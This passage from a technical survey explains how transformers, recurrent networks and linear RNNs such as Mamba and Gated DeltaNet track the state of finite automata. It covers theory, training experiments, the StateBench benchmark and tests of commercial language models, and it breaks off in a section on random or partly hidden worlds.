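Suppose cups A to E stand in positions 1 to 5, and "12" means swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2. The swaps, in order, are 12, 23, 45, 13, 24, 35, 12 and 45. The obvious procedure is to make them one at a time, which changes the arrangement from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ACBED, AEBCD, AEDCB, EADCB and finally EADBC. This takes eight steps because each swap acts on the result of the one before.

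A network can instead combine neighbouring swaps in a tree. Each five-digit code in the table lists, in order, the new positions of the cups that started in positions 1 to 5. For example, 12 followed by 23 gives 31245, because the cup in position 1 moves to 3, the one in 2 moves to 1, the one in 3 moves to 2, and the other two don't move.

| Layer | Combined swaps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 31245. Swaps 3–4: 32154. Swaps 5–6: 14523. Swaps 7–8: 21354 |
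| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 13254. Swaps 5–8: 25413 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 24531 |

The last code puts A in position 2, B in 4, C in 5, D in 3 and E in 1, which is again EADBC. Eight swaps take three layers, and doubling the number of swaps adds one layer.

The tree stores maps between states until the end, when the network applies the combined map to the starting state to get the current state. The code 25413 describes what swaps 5 to 8 do to any arrangement, so the network can compute it before it has computed the cups' arrangement after swap 4. In the corridor of four rooms, the map for RR sends room 1 to room 3, room 2 to room 4, and every other state to the reject state.

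Storing maps takes more memory than storing a state. To follow cup A alone, the step-by-step procedure stores one number, A's position. The tree must store the whole map for swaps 5 to 8, because A could be in any position when swap 5 begins.

Counting the swaps is even faster. There are eight, an even number, so the final arrangement is one that an even number of swaps can produce. A single layer can do this for an input of any fixed length. Attention adds up the swaps, and the rest of the layer looks up whether the total is even or odd. This gives only the parity of the arrangement, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements but doesn't locate any of the cups.

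### Shortcuts for every automaton

Liu and colleagues study networks that track the state after every input in a sequence of length T. They call a family of networks, one for each T, a *shortcut* if the number of layers grows more slowly than T. They look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially, since a wide enough network could store the answer for every possible sequence.

Their first theorem is that the tree works for every semiautomaton, with log₂ T layers (rounded up). In each layer, one attention head copies the map stored at the current position, another copies the map from an earlier position, and the rest of the layer combines the two. The earlier position is one step back in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. At position 6, for example, the stored map covers inputs 5 and 6 after one layer, inputs 3 to 6 after two, and all six after three. Extra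 symbols before the input map every state to the starting state, so the finished map at each position sends every state to the correct current one.

For solvable automata, Liu and colleagues use a Krohn-Rhodes cascade to show that the number of layers need not grow with the input length T. Their upper bound is proportional to |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. With five states, this expression is about 58, while the tree needs only seven layers for 100 inputs. The bound has an unspecified constant factor and the cascade may need fewer layers than it allows, but the comparison suggests that the tree may need fewer layers at ordinary lengths.

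A transformer needs only two layers to track a walker's position in a corridor, however many rooms the corridor has. This result assumes that a walker who meets a wall stays put and that the transformer has an extra operation called max-pooling. Adding up all the moves can give the wrong room, because blocked steps count as inputs but don't move the walker. In a corridor of four rooms, for example, a walker who starts in room 2 and receives RRRL ends in room 3, although the moves add up to room 4. The transformer instead finds the walker's latest visit to a wall and adds up only the moves since then. In the example, the walker was last at the right-hand wall after the third R, and one step left leads to room 3. The first layer computes running totals of the moves, and the second uses them to find the latest visit to a wall.

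Liu and colleagues also prove the conditional limit on non-solvable automata. Such an automaton can have as few as five states, because the group A5 can act on five states, as in Barrington's proof. These states can be pictured as the positions of a ball under five cups that the inputs rearrange. Liu and colleagues give the minimum as 60 states, but 60 is the number of elements in A5.

### What training finds

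The theorems prove that shortcuts exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. Training used at most a few million of the more than 10^30 possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorized the answers. For every semiautomaton, there was a depth at which the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99% of states correctly.

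The table shows the percentage of correct states for five of the semiautomata. The last column gives the median of the 20 runs.

| World | 2 layers, best | 4 layers, best | 8 layers, best | 16 layers, best | 8 layers, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of nine rooms | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 84.9 |
| Rearrangements of four objects | 17.6 | 27.1 | 72.5 | 99.9 | 43.6 |
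| Even rearrangements of five objects (A5) | 23.1 | 46.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 11.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 99.9 | 37.6 |

The best runs are not typical. Training was unstable, and some networks got worse after doing well. Even a network with 99% accuracy gets an average of one state wrong per sequence of 100.

The order of difficulty only partly follows the theory. The networks needed fewer layers for A5 than for rearranging four objects, even though the latter is solvable and A5 is not. The comparison is imperfect because the semiautomata had different inputs and the larger ones gave the networks more informative training labels. A tree with seven layers can handle any of the 19 semiautomata at this length, so the experiment cannot show whether a network has found a constant-depth method or a logarithmic-depth one.

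Liu and colleagues looked inside a few networks. In a four-layer network trained on the corridor, a head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over the earlier moves, as it would if it were adding them up. Heads in the last layer focused on recent visits to the walls. This pattern closely matches the two-layer construction, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that the other networks use the methods in their proofs.

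### Rare counts and longer inputs

A transformer trained on parity can be accurate on familiar kinds of input and still depend on the number of 1s. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length with different proportions of 1s. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as the proportion moved away from one half, while an LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect.

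A network that counts and then looks up the remainder would fail in this way. It has to learn separately that 19 is odd and 20 is even, so it cannot learn the remainder for counts it rarely encounters. Fewer than one in a million random strings of 40 symbols contain five or fewer 1s. Low counts do occur in training near the start of a string, but the network may have learned to handle them only there. Shifting the position numbers at random during training made the network much more accurate on low counts, which supports this explanation.

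Longer strings caused the same kind of failure. Transformers trained on 40-symbol strings lost accuracy soon after that length, on both parity and nested brackets. Random position shifts helped but did not solve the problem. The LSTM kept perfect accuracy up to 128 symbols, the longest length tested.

Transformers also became much less accurate on rearrangements of five objects when the training data included the state after only some of the inputs, but LSTMs did not. An LSTM has to learn one update that it can use at every step, while a transformer's shortcut needs labels that cover the intermediate quantities it uses.

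### Two mechanisms in language models

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined which of these methods language models use. They further trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on a million sequences, each consisting of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, to predict the arrangement after every step. Each method should produce a different pattern, or signature, in two kinds of measurement.

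One measurement uses linear probes to read the current arrangement from each layer's activations. If the network applied one update per layer, the longest sequence for which a probe could recover the arrangement would grow by one with each layer. If it combined updates in a tree, that length would double with each layer. With a constant-depth method, it would reach the full sequence length after a fixed number of layers.

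The other measurement is *activation patching*, which replaces activations from one run of the network with those from another. The researchers took a sequence and made a copy with a different first rearrangement. They ran the network on the copy, but in one layer they replaced the activations at the first t positions with those from the original sequence. If this restored the original answer, the information about the first rearrangement was still within those t positions. The smallest t that restores the answer doubles with each layer if the network combines rearrangements in a tree, but would grow by only one if it updated the state step by step.

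Some models matched the tree, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the *associative algorithm*. Others matched a *parity-associative algorithm*, which works out the parity of the arrangement in the early layers, as if by counting, and uses a tree for the rest. In these models, probes could read the parity long before the full arrangement, and patching in the middle layers produced arrangements with the wrong parity. Some of their early attention heads attended mainly to the rearrangements that change the parity, and the pure tree models had no such heads.

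The models showed no sign of step-by-step updating. None used a purely constant-depth method, even for three objects, where one exists. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a signature is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a mechanism. A match rules out procedures with different signatures, but the model may still differ in detail from the idealized tree.

Both groups were accurate up to a certain sequence length, often close to the training length, and then failed abruptly. The tree models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full arrangement did. These models failed first at combining the information that remained once the parity was known, which they seem to do by a brittle, possibly memorized, method.

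Chance strongly influences which mechanism a model learns. Changing only the order of the training examples could switch a model from one to the other. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the tree method if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative method if they had not. Model size made little difference.

Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which method a model learned by first training it on another task. Models trained first to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative method, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the tree. When new models were trained first to predict the next symbol in artificial documents whose symbols clustered by topic, they always learned the tree. Documents of completely random symbols had no such effect. Two models with equally good scores can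 therefore compute the state differently because of their earlier training.

### Networks that track part of the state

Transformers can also learn to track the state only partially. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers with three or four layers on sequences of 100 rearrangements, for which a tree would need seven layers. The networks computed the exact state for the first few positions, but after that they usually tracked only a class of possible states and guessed among its members.

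One network was trained on the 12 even rearrangements of four objects, which fall into three classes of four. From position 17 onwards, it predicted the correct class 99.96% of the time but the correct arrangement only 24.98% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the four arrangements in a class. Another network was trained on all 24 rearrangements for five million updates. It was reliable up to position 9, after which it predicted the correct parity 99.67% of the time but the correct arrangement only about one time in twelve.

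Zhang and Li explain the size of the classes by proving that they contain exactly the information that one can always recover from how often each input occurs, without knowing the order. Shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the networks' predictions at later positions, so the networks nearly ignored order there. In a different training setup, however, five of 21 networks tracked finer classes.

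Recurrent networks passed through different partial solutions before they learned to track the full state. On the even rearrangements of five objects, all six LSTMs and related networks at one stage tracked only the positions of two particular objects, which left three possible arrangements of the others. Zhang and Li identified the few directions in a network's activations that carried this information and replaced their values with those from another sequence. Over the next 50 inputs, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the two objects from the other sequence.

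A network can track two cups without tracking the others if it updates their positions one swap at a time, because their new positions depend only on their current positions and the next swap. A network that combines blocks of swaps in a tree has to track every cup, because any of them might be the relevant one when a later block begins. Zhang and Li prove that partial descriptions that a network can combine in any grouping must respect the structure of the whole group, as parity does. They did not find the two-cup kind of solution in any of their standard transformers, although the proof doesn't rule out a transformer learning it.

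### Writing out the states

A transformer that writes down each state before computing the next doesn't need a shortcut, since it applies only one update at a time. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes about T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to recognize every regular language. They also found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little. A tree needs only logarithmically many layers because each layer updates every position at once, but a written step adds just one token.

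Zhang and colleagues traced how their transformers, which wrote out the state after every input, update that state. Attention brings the next input to the position of the last written state. The feedforward parts of the final layers then combine the input and the state, using groups of neurons that each promote one new state.

Corrupting the written states confirmed that the network relies on the latest one. Its predictions stayed almost perfect when the researchers corrupted an older state, but accuracy fell to 1.7% when they corrupted the latest. Networks trained with such errors recovered to 89.6%, so they had another source for the correct state. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these networks retrieve it from their own activations at the previous step, in which case the written text is no longer a complete record of the computation.

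Another test was whether the networks depended on familiar combinations of inputs. Each training sequence drew its rearrangements from a single subset, while the test sequences mixed subsets. The transformer that wrote out its states handled the mixed sequences perfectly, but an LSTM did not.

But the same networks failed on longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, the transformer got 99% of sequences entirely right at length 20, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. The LSTM was perfect at all of these lengths. A network may therefore have learned the correct update and still be unable to keep applying it over longer sequences.

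In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness even at the input lengths used in training. They measured how few examples a network needed to learn modular addition. For sums modulo 5 of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it read the whole input before writing out the running totals. It needed about two million if it had to give the running total immediately after each number, without reading its earlier answers.

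The next experiment compared one network that learned all input lengths up to ten with separate networks that each learned one length. If learning one length helps with another, the single network should need fewer examples than the separate ones combined. The single transformer that wrote out the totals needed about 3.6 times as many. An LSTM that gave each total immediately needed far fewer, as expected of a network that applies the same update at every step.

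A plausible reason is that the transformer has trouble finding the next input. When all the inputs come before all the totals, the distance from a total back to its input depends on the sequence's length, so a network can learn a different distance for each length. Results from Liu and colleagues support this explanation. When they placed each state directly after its input and made the network favour nearby positions, the transformer stayed perfectly accurate on unusual counts and longer strings. Without the preference for nearby positions, writing out the states did not improve performance on longer strings, since the network could use the old shortcut instead of the written states.

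Another option is to pass activations from one token to the next without writing anything. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a network of this kind tracked swaps of five objects with 97% accuracy at eight times the training length, compared with under 1% for an ordinary transformer. When it passed activations only once every four tokens, its accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%, but it still got 99% on parity over 64 symbols. A network can compute parity despite these gaps because it can count the symbols within each one. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) also reports large gains from recurrence that bigger fixed-depth transformers did not match, though accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

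### Whether a shortcut represents the world

The shortcut that Liu and colleagues construct, a tree, gives the correct state after every input for every sequence up to its maximum length, so no test of recovery restricted to those lengths could distinguish it from the automaton. The tree also seems to have both parts of a world model, because the maps it stores correctly describe the effects of the rules and the state appears in its last layer. If having a world model required going through the states in order, a person who notices that two identical swaps cancel out and skips them both would not qualify.

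Counting is harder to defend, because a light switch is in the same state after four presses as after 20. A network that counts presses treats the two cases differently, so it can be right after 20 presses and wrong after four. The compression test checks for this kind of error. The dependence on length that Ebrahimi and colleagues found raises a similar objection, because the rules of addition do not change with the number of terms.

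*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that a state becomes harder for a network to use as it moves into deeper layers. In a tree, the state after eight inputs is ready in layer 3, but the state after 100 inputs is not ready until layer 7. After a longer sequence, the network therefore has fewer layers left to use the state, for example to choose a legal move. An LSTM's state is available in the same place after every input.

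It is also unclear how often language models compute states in either of these ways outside such exercises. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied models that read about objects moving between boxes. The models worked out the contents of one box when the question named it, instead of building up a record of all the boxes as they read.

Counting is harder to defend as a world model than the tree is. Everything the tree stores describes the world, and its main defect is a limit on sequence length, so it can reasonably be called a world model with a limited range. A network that counts has learned how the switch behaves only for the numbers of presses covered in training. Accuracy on ordinary test sequences cannot distinguish the two networks. A better test is to change the proportion of presses while keeping the length fixed, which should make the counting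 network start to fail but not affect the one that combines maps.

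## How well recurrent networks and current language models track state

A network can lose track of a state for three reasons. Its architecture may be unable to represent the automaton at every input length, whatever its weights. The architecture may be able to represent it, but training may not find the right weights. Or training may find weights that work only up to a certain length. A wrong answer looks the same in each case, but only the first requires a new architecture. Recurrent networks provide examples of all three, because small changes to how they update their hidden state affect which automata they can track.

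### Why an ordinary RNN can follow any automaton

An ordinary RNN takes a weighted sum of its previous hidden state and the current input, then applies a nonlinear function, such as a threshold. It can track an automaton by having one unit for each pair of a state and an input symbol. The unit for state q and symbol a receives 1 from the previous step if the last transition led to q, and another 1 if the current symbol is a. It switches on only if the total is 2, which means that the automaton is in q and reading a.

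The light switch needs four units: "off, press", "off, wait", "on, press" and "on, wait". If "off, press" was the last unit to activate, the light is now on. Another press gives "on, press" a total of 2 and every other unit at most 1. The five cups have 120 arrangements and ten swaps, so they would need 1,200 units. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues use standard constructions of this kind, which date from the 1950s, to show that a single recurrent layer can recognize any regular language.

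The threshold also makes RNNs slow to train, because a computer can combine linear updates in pairs but generally can't do this when there is a threshold between them. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods that solve for all the steps at once by repeated approximation. These methods need a lot of memory, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds they will take.

### Why S4 and Mamba cannot

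S4 and Mamba are early linear RNNs from the state-space family. Both multiply the old hidden state by a matrix A and add a contribution from the input. A is the same at every step in S4, while in Mamba it depends on the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own factor without mixing them.

Merrill and colleagues prove that TC0 circuits, which have fixed depth, can simulate both S4 and Mamba. Each hidden state is a sum of contributions from earlier inputs, each multiplied by every later transition matrix A. These products are powers of a single matrix in S4 and reduce to products of ordinary numbers in Mamba, and TC0 circuits can compute both kinds. S4 and Mamba apply nonlinear functions only between layers, not between time steps, so these functions add only a fixed amount of depth.

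With log precision and a fixed number of layers, S4 and Mamba therefore cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps unless TC0 equals NC1. Transformers have the same conditional limit. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the limit on state-space models to precision whose number of bits can grow polynomially with the input length.

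One solution is to let the whole matrix depend on the input. To follow a ball under five cups, the hidden state can be five numbers, 1 for the ball's position and 0 for the others. The matrix for swapping positions 1 and 2 exchanges the first two numbers. These updates need no threshold, and a computer can still combine them in pairs. Merrill and colleagues prove that one layer of this kind, which they call IDS4, can recognize any regular language.

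They then trained networks on the three groups of 60 elements described earlier and recorded how many layers each architecture needed for over 90% accuracy. One layer of an RNN or IDS4 was enough for all three groups at every length tested. On the two groups where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. One of those groups is solvable, so the TC0 limit does not explain the result there. Merrill and colleagues note that these architectures may be unable to represent a solution, or training may have trouble finding one.

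Lee (2026), in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, summarizes a related theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues about diagonal networks whose multipliers can be complex numbers. Such a network with k layers can track a group if and only if the group breaks down into at most k stages within which the order of operations doesn't matter. Tracking three cups takes two layers, and no number of layers is enough for five. Mamba's multipliers are restricted further, to real numbers between 0 and 1.

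### A switch in one number

The effect of this restriction is easiest to see when the hidden state is a single number:

h_t = a·h_{t−1} + b

Here a and b depend on the current input. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, show how this network can follow the light switch. The state is 0 when the light is off and 1 when it is on. For a wait, a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the state unchanged. For a press, a = −1 and b = 1, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

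Suppose instead that a cannot be negative. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, repeated presses give 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. Each press changes the value less than the last, until the change is too small for the computer to store. After that, the value is the same whether the number of presses is odd or even. With a = 1 and b = 1, the network counts the presses. But the count eventually becomes too large to store, and the rest of the network must learn to tell odd numbers from even ones.

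The easier switch, with separate "on" and "off" buttons, needs only multipliers of 0 and 1. "On" has a = 0 and b = 1, "off" has a = 0 and b = 0, and a wait has a = 1 and b = 0, so the state stays the same through any number of waits. This is the flip-flop, which is hard for transformers on long inputs, so even a restricted linear RNN has an advantage over them there.

When the hidden state has many numbers, the *eigenvalues* of the matrix play the role of the multiplier. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in a particular direction, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses them. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a finite-precision linear RNN can solve parity at every length only if at least one matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue.

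Counting modulo three takes more than a multiplier of −1, which can only alternate between two values. A counter with three states needs something like a rotation by 120 degrees. Such a rotation has complex eigenvalues, so no product of real diagonal matrices can produce it.

### Gated DeltaNet and the eigenvalue −1

Gated DeltaNet, the linear RNN in Olmo Hybrid, can mix the numbers in its hidden state. Its update is

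S_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The hidden state S is a matrix that works like a lookup table. The key k_t, a unit vector, picks out the entry to change, and v_t is the new value. The write strength β_t controls how much of the old entry remains. The gate α_t, between 0 and 1, can scale down the whole table. I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it changes nothing.

If we ignore the gate, the update multiplies the part of the stored state along k by 1 − β and leaves the part perpendicular to k unchanged. The matrix I − βkkᵀ therefore has eigenvalues 1 − β and 1.

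| Write strength β | Eigenvalue 1 − β | Effect on the old entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Keeps it |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Halves it |
| 1 | 0 | Erases it |
| 2 | −1 | Reverses its sign |

In the original design, β cannot exceed 1. Grazzi and colleagues double its range in DeltaNet, the version without the gate α, so that the eigenvalue can reach −1. They make a similar change to Mamba's multipliers, and neither change adds computation.

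With β = 2, the update can also swap two cups. If k = (1/√2, −1/√2), then I − 2kkᵀ is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps two numbers. Moving three cups in a cycle takes two swaps and therefore two such matrices, but a single DeltaNet update has only one.

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The table shows the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. The arithmetic task has no brackets, so a finite automaton can solve it.

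| Network | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Not applicable | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With the wider range, both networks solved parity, but only DeltaNet came close to solving arithmetic, which is consistent with the theory about rotations. Grazzi and colleagues also trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters using the wider range. Training was stable, and the models predicted text about as well as the originals.

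Accuracy also depends on how the input encodes the updates. One layer of DeltaNet with the wider range fully learned to track five objects when each input could only swap two of them. When a single input could be any rearrangement of the five, every network's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens gave DeltaNet more updates per rearrangement, and a five-layer network then did well up to about 50 rearrangements.

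### Able to represent a rule but not to learn it

Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear RNNs can recognize every regular language if each update can multiply enough of these matrices together and the network has enough layers. Later work proved that Gated DeltaNet with the wider range can solve every finite-state problem even with one such matrix per update. But these theorems don't guarantee that training will find a solution.

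Mishra and colleagues trained four recurrent networks on sequences of 128 rearrangements of three objects and tested them on up to 512. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range did not learn the task. Gated DeltaProduct, which uses two matrices per update and can represent the solution exactly, was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then got worse. Two nonlinear RNNs, a GRU (a relative of the LSTM) and the researchers' own M²RNN, stayed at 99.5% or higher up to length 512.

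Nonlinear RNNs have usually been worse language models than linear ones. Mishra and colleagues attribute this mainly to their small hidden state, so M²RNN stores a matrix instead of a short list of numbers. M²RNN is still slow to train, but a model may need only a few such layers. In a hybrid model, replacing one linear layer with M²RNN improved accuracy about as much as replacing every linear layer, and reduced training speed by at most 6%.

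### What rounding makes possible

In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* corrected part of the theory about negative eigenvalues. The earlier proof assumes exact multiplication, but computers round the results, and rounding can keep a hidden state alternating even if no eigenvalue is negative.

For example, take a computer that rounds every product to two decimal places. With β = 1 and k = (−0.8, 0.6), the matrix I − kkᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. Suppose the hidden state is (0.12, 0.15) and the light is off. A press gives:

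- 0.36 × 0.12 + 0.48 × 0.15, which rounds to 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11;
- 0.48 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.15, which rounds to 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16.

The next press turns (0.11, 0.16) back into (0.12, 0.15), so the two pairs can stand for on and off. With exact arithmetic, the first press would give (0.1152, 0.1536), and further presses would change nothing. The researchers developed this construction with help from two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

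Some linear RNNs can track periodic states without negative eigenvalues or rounding. For example, two matrices can each have 1 as their only eigenvalue while their product, applied six times, returns every state to its starting point. A network that uses one matrix for the symbol a and the other for b can therefore count repetitions of ab modulo six. Gated DeltaNet cannot use these matrices because they do not have the form its update requires.

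The paper proves that Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues can solve every aperiodic problem and at least some periodic ones. In one sentence, the paper describes this network as limited to aperiodic problems, which contradicts the theorem. Nobody knows whether the network can solve all solvable problems, or whether higher precision or added attention layers would help. A hybrid with attention layers could solve all of them if it could compute remainders.

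### Training networks on StateBench

StateBench, the benchmark in the same paper, tests all four levels of state tracking. Each problem gives several variables starting values and then lists updates to them. The researchers first create a problem at the general level, which mixes swaps with new values. They then make three easier versions by changing the updates:

- In the solvable version, amounts to add replace the swaps.
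- In the aperiodic version, each variable instead receives the value it would have received in the swap.
- In the r-trivial version, every update repeats the variable's starting value.

The four versions have the same number of variables and the same number of updates. But the two easier levels largely test whether a model can find a line in a long text. At the r-trivial level, any line about a variable gives the answer, and at the aperiodic level, the latest line about it does.

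The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on problems with up to 64,000 updates, 250 times the longest training length. The hybrids combine Gated DeltaNet with attention layers.

| Network | R-trivial, aperiodic and solvable | General |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without positional encoding | Gets worse as soon as problems exceed 256 updates | Not fully learned even up to 256 |
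| Transformer with rotary positional encoding | Gets worse after roughly 10 times the training length | Not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | Perfect | Perfect up to 256, then gets worse at once |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | Perfect | Lasts to roughly 10 times the training length |
| Hybrid, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | Nearly perfect | Gets worse sooner than the other hybrid |
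| Hybrid, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | Nearly perfect | Lasts longer than the other hybrid |

The ranking of the architectures broadly matches the theory, but the transformers unexpectedly failed on long r-trivial problems. In theory, transformers can represent every r-trivial problem, and C-RASP, the counting language that usually predicts when they generalize, includes all of them. The failure does not contradict the C-RASP guarantee, which assumes an idealized form of training. It may be hard for attention to pick out the lines about one variable from tens of thousands.

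At the general level, the TC0 limit doesn't explain why the transformers failed within the training lengths. A tree can combine 256 updates in eight rounds, and smaller transformers have learned to track 100 rearrangements, so the result is better evidence of a learning failure than of an architectural limit. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range can represent the general problems at every length, but the solution it learned worked only up to a certain length.

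The most surprising result is that Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues performed perfectly on solvable problems. The rounding construction shows how a network of this type could track a periodic state, but the researchers do not show that their trained networks use rounding.

StateBench may also have created a shortcut in the way it makes the solvable problems. It appears to choose the amounts to add so that each variable ends up with the value it would have received in the original swap. Suppose three variables hold 10, 37 and 59, and addition is modulo 100. If the new value must be one of these three, "add 27" can only turn 10 into 37. A network could then work out the new value without knowing the old one, which would make the problem more like an aperiodic one. This would be less reliable with many variables, since different pairs of values could have the same difference. Testing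 the same networks with randomly chosen amounts would show whether they depend on the shortcut.

Other recurrent designs also fail on inputs beyond some length. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* found that allowing a moderate number of extra recurrent steps during testing let models handle longer inputs, but only up to a limit. Its best results depended on representing each operation as a single symbol.

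### How much data the networks need

Recurrent networks can also learn to track states from much less data, even when the test sequences are no longer than the training ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this in more than 200,000 training runs. For each task, they searched for the smallest training set that let at least one of 15 runs reach almost zero error on new sequences of the same lengths.

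The table gives the number of training sequences needed to learn parity. Like IDS4, the dense state-space model is a linear RNN whose whole matrix depends on the input.

| Longest sequence | Labels | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Final answer only | 549 | 21 | 27 |
| 20 | Final answer only | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| 30 | Final answer only | Not learned | 54 | 70 |
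| 10 | Answer after every symbol | 313 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | Answer after every symbol | About 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | Answer after every symbol | About 11,700 | 2 | 1 |

When training provides the correct answer after every symbol, longer sequences help the recurrent networks because each one contains more examples of the same update. A single sequence of up to 30 symbols was enough for the dense model. The transformer needed more sequences as they got longer, even though each one also provided more labels.

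Recurrent networks sometimes need more data than transformers. When the networks had to read the whole input before writing the running answers, the LSTM needed about 13,400 sequences of up to 20 symbols, while the transformer needed 744. The LSTM had to store the entire input in a hidden state of fixed size, whereas the transformer could look back at it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues use a *sharing factor* to compare one network for all lengths with a separate network for each length. It is the total number of examples the separate networks needed, divided by the number the single network needed. A value well above 1 suggests that learning one length helps with the others.

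For addition modulo 5, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in every format. The LSTM and the dense model had factors of about 1 when they wrote out the running totals after reading the whole input, and far above 1 in the other two formats. In those two formats, Mamba shared slightly more than the transformer but much less than the LSTM. The pattern was the same for rearrangements of five objects.

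The sharing factor also matched performance on longer sequences. At twice the training length, the transformer was at or close to chance in every setting, even with the largest training sets. With an answer after every symbol, the dense model was essentially perfect at that length, and the LSTM was too in most settings. A transformer that needs separate examples for each length has probably not learned an update it can reuse, so more data from the same range of lengths is unlikely to improve its performance on longer sequences.

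### Pretrained and frontier models

The StateBench paper also tested language models that had not trained on the benchmark. The largest open ones were Olmo 3, a transformer, and its hybrid version, each with 7 billion parameters. Each model had to choose the correct final state from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper presented each problem in six formats and reported each model's best score among them.

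Even with this advantage, neither 7B model learned to track general finite states. Both did well on r-trivial problems and got about 90% of aperiodic ones right, with lower scores on longer inputs. On general problems, every open model was at chance at every length. The hybrid's Gated DeltaNet layers can represent these problems because they allow negative eigenvalues. Much smaller networks of the same type learned them when trained on StateBench. Ordinary pretraining evidently did not teach the hybrid to solve them, at least not in a form it could use without further training.

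The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to produce the final state themselves instead of choosing from options, so chance accuracy was close to zero. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On solvable and general problems, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs reached between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is very roughly 400 to 4,000 updates, judging by the typical length of StateBench prompts.

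The paper calls them "frontier reasoning LLMs" but does not state how much reasoning they could do before answering or whether they could use tools. Both affect what the scores mean. A model that could run code would need only a short program to carry out the updates. A model that could write out every state would have a much easier task than one that had to answer immediately.

The models could also score low on long problems even if they apply single updates reliably, because mistakes accumulate. A model that wrote out every state and made an independent mistake on 0.1% of updates would complete 1,000 updates without error about 37% of the time, and 4,000 less than 2% of the time. Some mistakes would not matter, because a later update might overwrite the wrong value, but most updates at the two harder levels depend on earlier values. Repeating the test with fixed reasoning limits, with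 and without code, would show how much of the decline comes from accumulated mistakes.

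## Worlds that are random, partly hidden or not known in advance

Street directions, Othello and cup swaps suit DFA tests unusually well. The tests depend on five assumptions about the world, and variations on the corridor of four rooms show what goes wrong when each one doesn't hold.

| Assumption | Corridor without it | Problem for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| The tester knows the states and transitions | Nobody has a floor plan | There is no way to choose two walks that end in the same room |
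| The tester knows the alphabet | The record is a video instead of a list of L's and R's | Someone must first decide what counts as one move |
| Each input has exactly one result | The floor is slippery, so some steps fail | The walk R can end in room 1 or room 2 |
| The record includes every action | Someone sometimes moves the walker without recording it | Two identical records can end in different rooms |
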